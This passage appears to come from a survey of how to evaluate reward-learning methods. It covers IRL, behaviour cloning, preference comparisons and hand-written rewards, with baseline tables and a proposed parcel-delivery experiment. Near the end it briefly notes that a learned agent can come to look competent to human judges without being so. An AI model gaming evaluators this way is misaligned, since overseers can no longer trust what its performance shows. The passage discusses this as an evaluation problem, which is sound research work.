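Some of these are still maintained, though upkeep varies. The DERAIL tasks are part of seals, a package that also removes clues such as episode endings from standard benchmarks. Its guide describes it as under active development. "imitation" had its first stable release in October 2023, according to its *Release Notes* (2023), and the software index ecosyste.ms lists its last code update as January 2025. BASALT became a fixed benchmark in 2023, with 13,928 videos of people playing and 3,049 human comparisons. There is little evidence of how much researchers still use BASALT or MAGICAL.

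No suite from 2025 or 2026 appears to test demonstrations, comparisons and written rewards on the same tasks. The nearest is *Residual Reward Models* (2025), which starts with a rough reward and learns a correction from comparisons. The rough reward can be hand-written, inferred from demonstrations or written by a language model. On robot-arm tasks, starting from the hand-written reward worked well and starting from the inferred one worked slightly less well, while on tasks with camera images the inferred one worked best. Since comparisons corrected all three, the results don't show how each would have done alone. *CoRe* (2026) compares reward code with preferences, but a language model wrote the code and another model supplied the preferences. It sets a good example by using the same model for all methods that write code, and the same model for all that need preference labels.

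### What each baseline is for

A result like "IRL reached 80% of the expert's score" is hard to interpret without knowing what simpler methods would have scored with the same resources. These are the most useful baselines:

| Baseline | What beating it shows |
|---|---|
| Zero or random reward | The learned reward contains some information about the task |
| The same constant reward at every step | The score doesn't come only from making episodes longer or shorter |
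| Behaviour cloning on the same demonstrations | Inferring a reward added something to copying |
| A reward that an expert wrote in the same time | Collecting human data was a better use of the time than writing a formula |
| Comparisons that took the same human minutes | Demonstrations were the better kind of input to collect |
| Training on the true reward | The learned reward is easier to train on, since it can't be more correct |

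The true reward is mostly a check on the optimiser. If an agent trained on it does badly, the optimiser has failed and the test can't distinguish good rewards from bad ones. A reward given only for success is also a sensible baseline, and *RDA* (2026) includes one with the same computing budget as its own method.

The time limit on writing the reward is easy to overlook. *RDA* uses rewards written by the benchmarks' developers as a strong baseline. Those rewards may have taken days to write, so if IRL loses to one, that doesn't show that IRL is a worse use of an hour.

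A fair comparison requires tuning behavioural cloning as much as the other methods. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) automatically tuned a range of imitation methods in one set-up, and mainly recommended considering methods without adversarial training.

### A worked test

The following design puts these pieces together. It is a proposal, and the numbers are only illustrative.

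Participants deliver parcels in a simulated city with a few hundred junctions. The true reward deducts 0.25 points per minute, 2 per hill and 20 for driving along a footpath, but nothing for tunnels. Some roads are icy, so the van occasionally misses a turn and the driver has to recover. Participants practise first and earn money according to their points. They see only the total for each trip, because anyone who saw the formula could copy it out when asked to write a reward.

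**People and budgets.** Everyone has some experience of reinforcement learning, because one group has to write a reward. The experimenter assigns them to four groups at random and gives each person 30 minutes:

| Group | What 30 minutes buys |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 24 trips, at 75 seconds each |
| Comparisons | 180 pairs of trips, at 10 seconds each |
| Both | 8 trips and 120 pairs |
| Written reward | One formula, with as many training runs as fit |

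Larian and colleagues gave each teaching method the same number of inputs, but a budget in minutes also counts time spent waiting.

IRL and cloning use the same 24 trips, so a difference between them can't come from the drivers. With about 45 people per group, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations between two groups. Four groups of that size require 180 people and 90 hours, plus practice time. For comparison, the judges in the 2022 BASALT competition worked for 273 hours.

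**Tuning.** The experimenter tries 13 randomly chosen settings for each method, using a different city and different people's data from those in the main test. For every method, the experimenter may use the true reward to choose among the settings, then fixes the choice before the main test. Thirteen random settings have about an even chance of including one of the best 5%, since $1 - 0.95^{13} \approx 0.49$.

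One test gives IRL a deliberately wrong model of the human. Half the people in each group practise and work with a map that leaves out a short tunnel, but IRL assumes that they knew about it. The experimenter then runs IRL again with the correct choice set, and the difference in regret between the two runs measures the effect of the wrong model. Learning from comparisons should suffer less from this error, so a fair test also has to use a wrong model of how people compare. For example, the program could fit the Bradley-Terry model with total reward after the experimenter told people to judge by regret.

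The held-out test city has a new layout, more ice and many more tunnels. The experimenter freezes each reward and uses it to train a new agent there from scratch, but tests the cloned policy unchanged. A new agent also trains in the original city, since Glazer and colleagues showed that a reward can fail even when the environment stays the same. In another of their experiments, new agents trained with rewards learned on one robot-arm task reached 82–93% of the intended speed on that task, but only 20–50% on others.

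**Light and heavy optimisation.** Each new agent starts from the same simple policy. The experimenter measures the agent's true regret with a strong penalty for moving away from that policy, then a weak penalty, then none. The city is small enough that, without a penalty, a planner can find the exact best policy for the learned reward. This condition is the harshest test of errors in the reward, such as a missing footpath penalty.

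The final score could be scaled so that an agent trained on zero reward gets 0 and one trained on the true reward gets 1. If these two agents have regrets of 6 and 0.2 points per trip, and the IRL agent has a regret of 1.5, IRL scores $(6-1.5)/(6-0.2) = 0.78$.

### Reading the results

| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| IRL beats cloning in the new city but not the old one | IRL if conditions will change, cloning if they won't |
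| IRL beats cloning in both cities | Inferring a reward even for a fixed task |
| Comparisons beat IRL for the same minutes | Asking people to judge trips instead of driving them |
| The group with both inputs beats the groups with one | Splitting the time between demonstrations and comparisons |
| The written reward does best in both cities | Writing the reward, when people can name what matters |
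| IRL does well only when it knows who had the tunnel on their map | Comparisons, unless the analyst can find out what people knew |
| A learned reward leads with a penalty but not without one | That reward, with limited optimisation |
| The agent trained on the true reward does badly | Nothing, because the optimiser failed |

The design favours methods that use a weighted sum of features, because the true reward is also a weighted sum. A second version should therefore add a term to the true reward that isn't on the feature list, such as a bonus for passing a bakery. Cloning and neural reward models might learn it from the map.

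### Tasks with no true reward

Most of this design fails for a task like taking a scenic picture of a waterfall, because nobody can calculate regret for it. An experimenter could assign points for height and symmetry, but the test would then measure how well a method recovers those points rather than whether it learned what people find scenic.

Human judges are the obvious substitute, but BASALT's scores came from their pairwise judgments and have meaning only relative to the other agents in the pool. A score of 0.7 in 2021 is therefore not comparable with one in 2022. Including the same cloned agent, random agent and human players each time would help make scores comparable across years. The judgments are also noisy. Shah and colleagues thought it plausible that repeating the 2021 evaluation would reorder the top three teams. In 2022, even after the organisers changed how they recruited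 judges, 28% to 44% of answers were draws, depending on the task.

Judges can miss the same faults that the training process misses. A method trained on people's comparisons has an advantage if similar people make the final comparisons from similar videos, because an agent that has learned to look competent will be rated well both times. Longer videos and other camera angles would help judges catch some of these cases. Judges could also answer factual questions about what the agent did, as BASALT's judges did in 2022.
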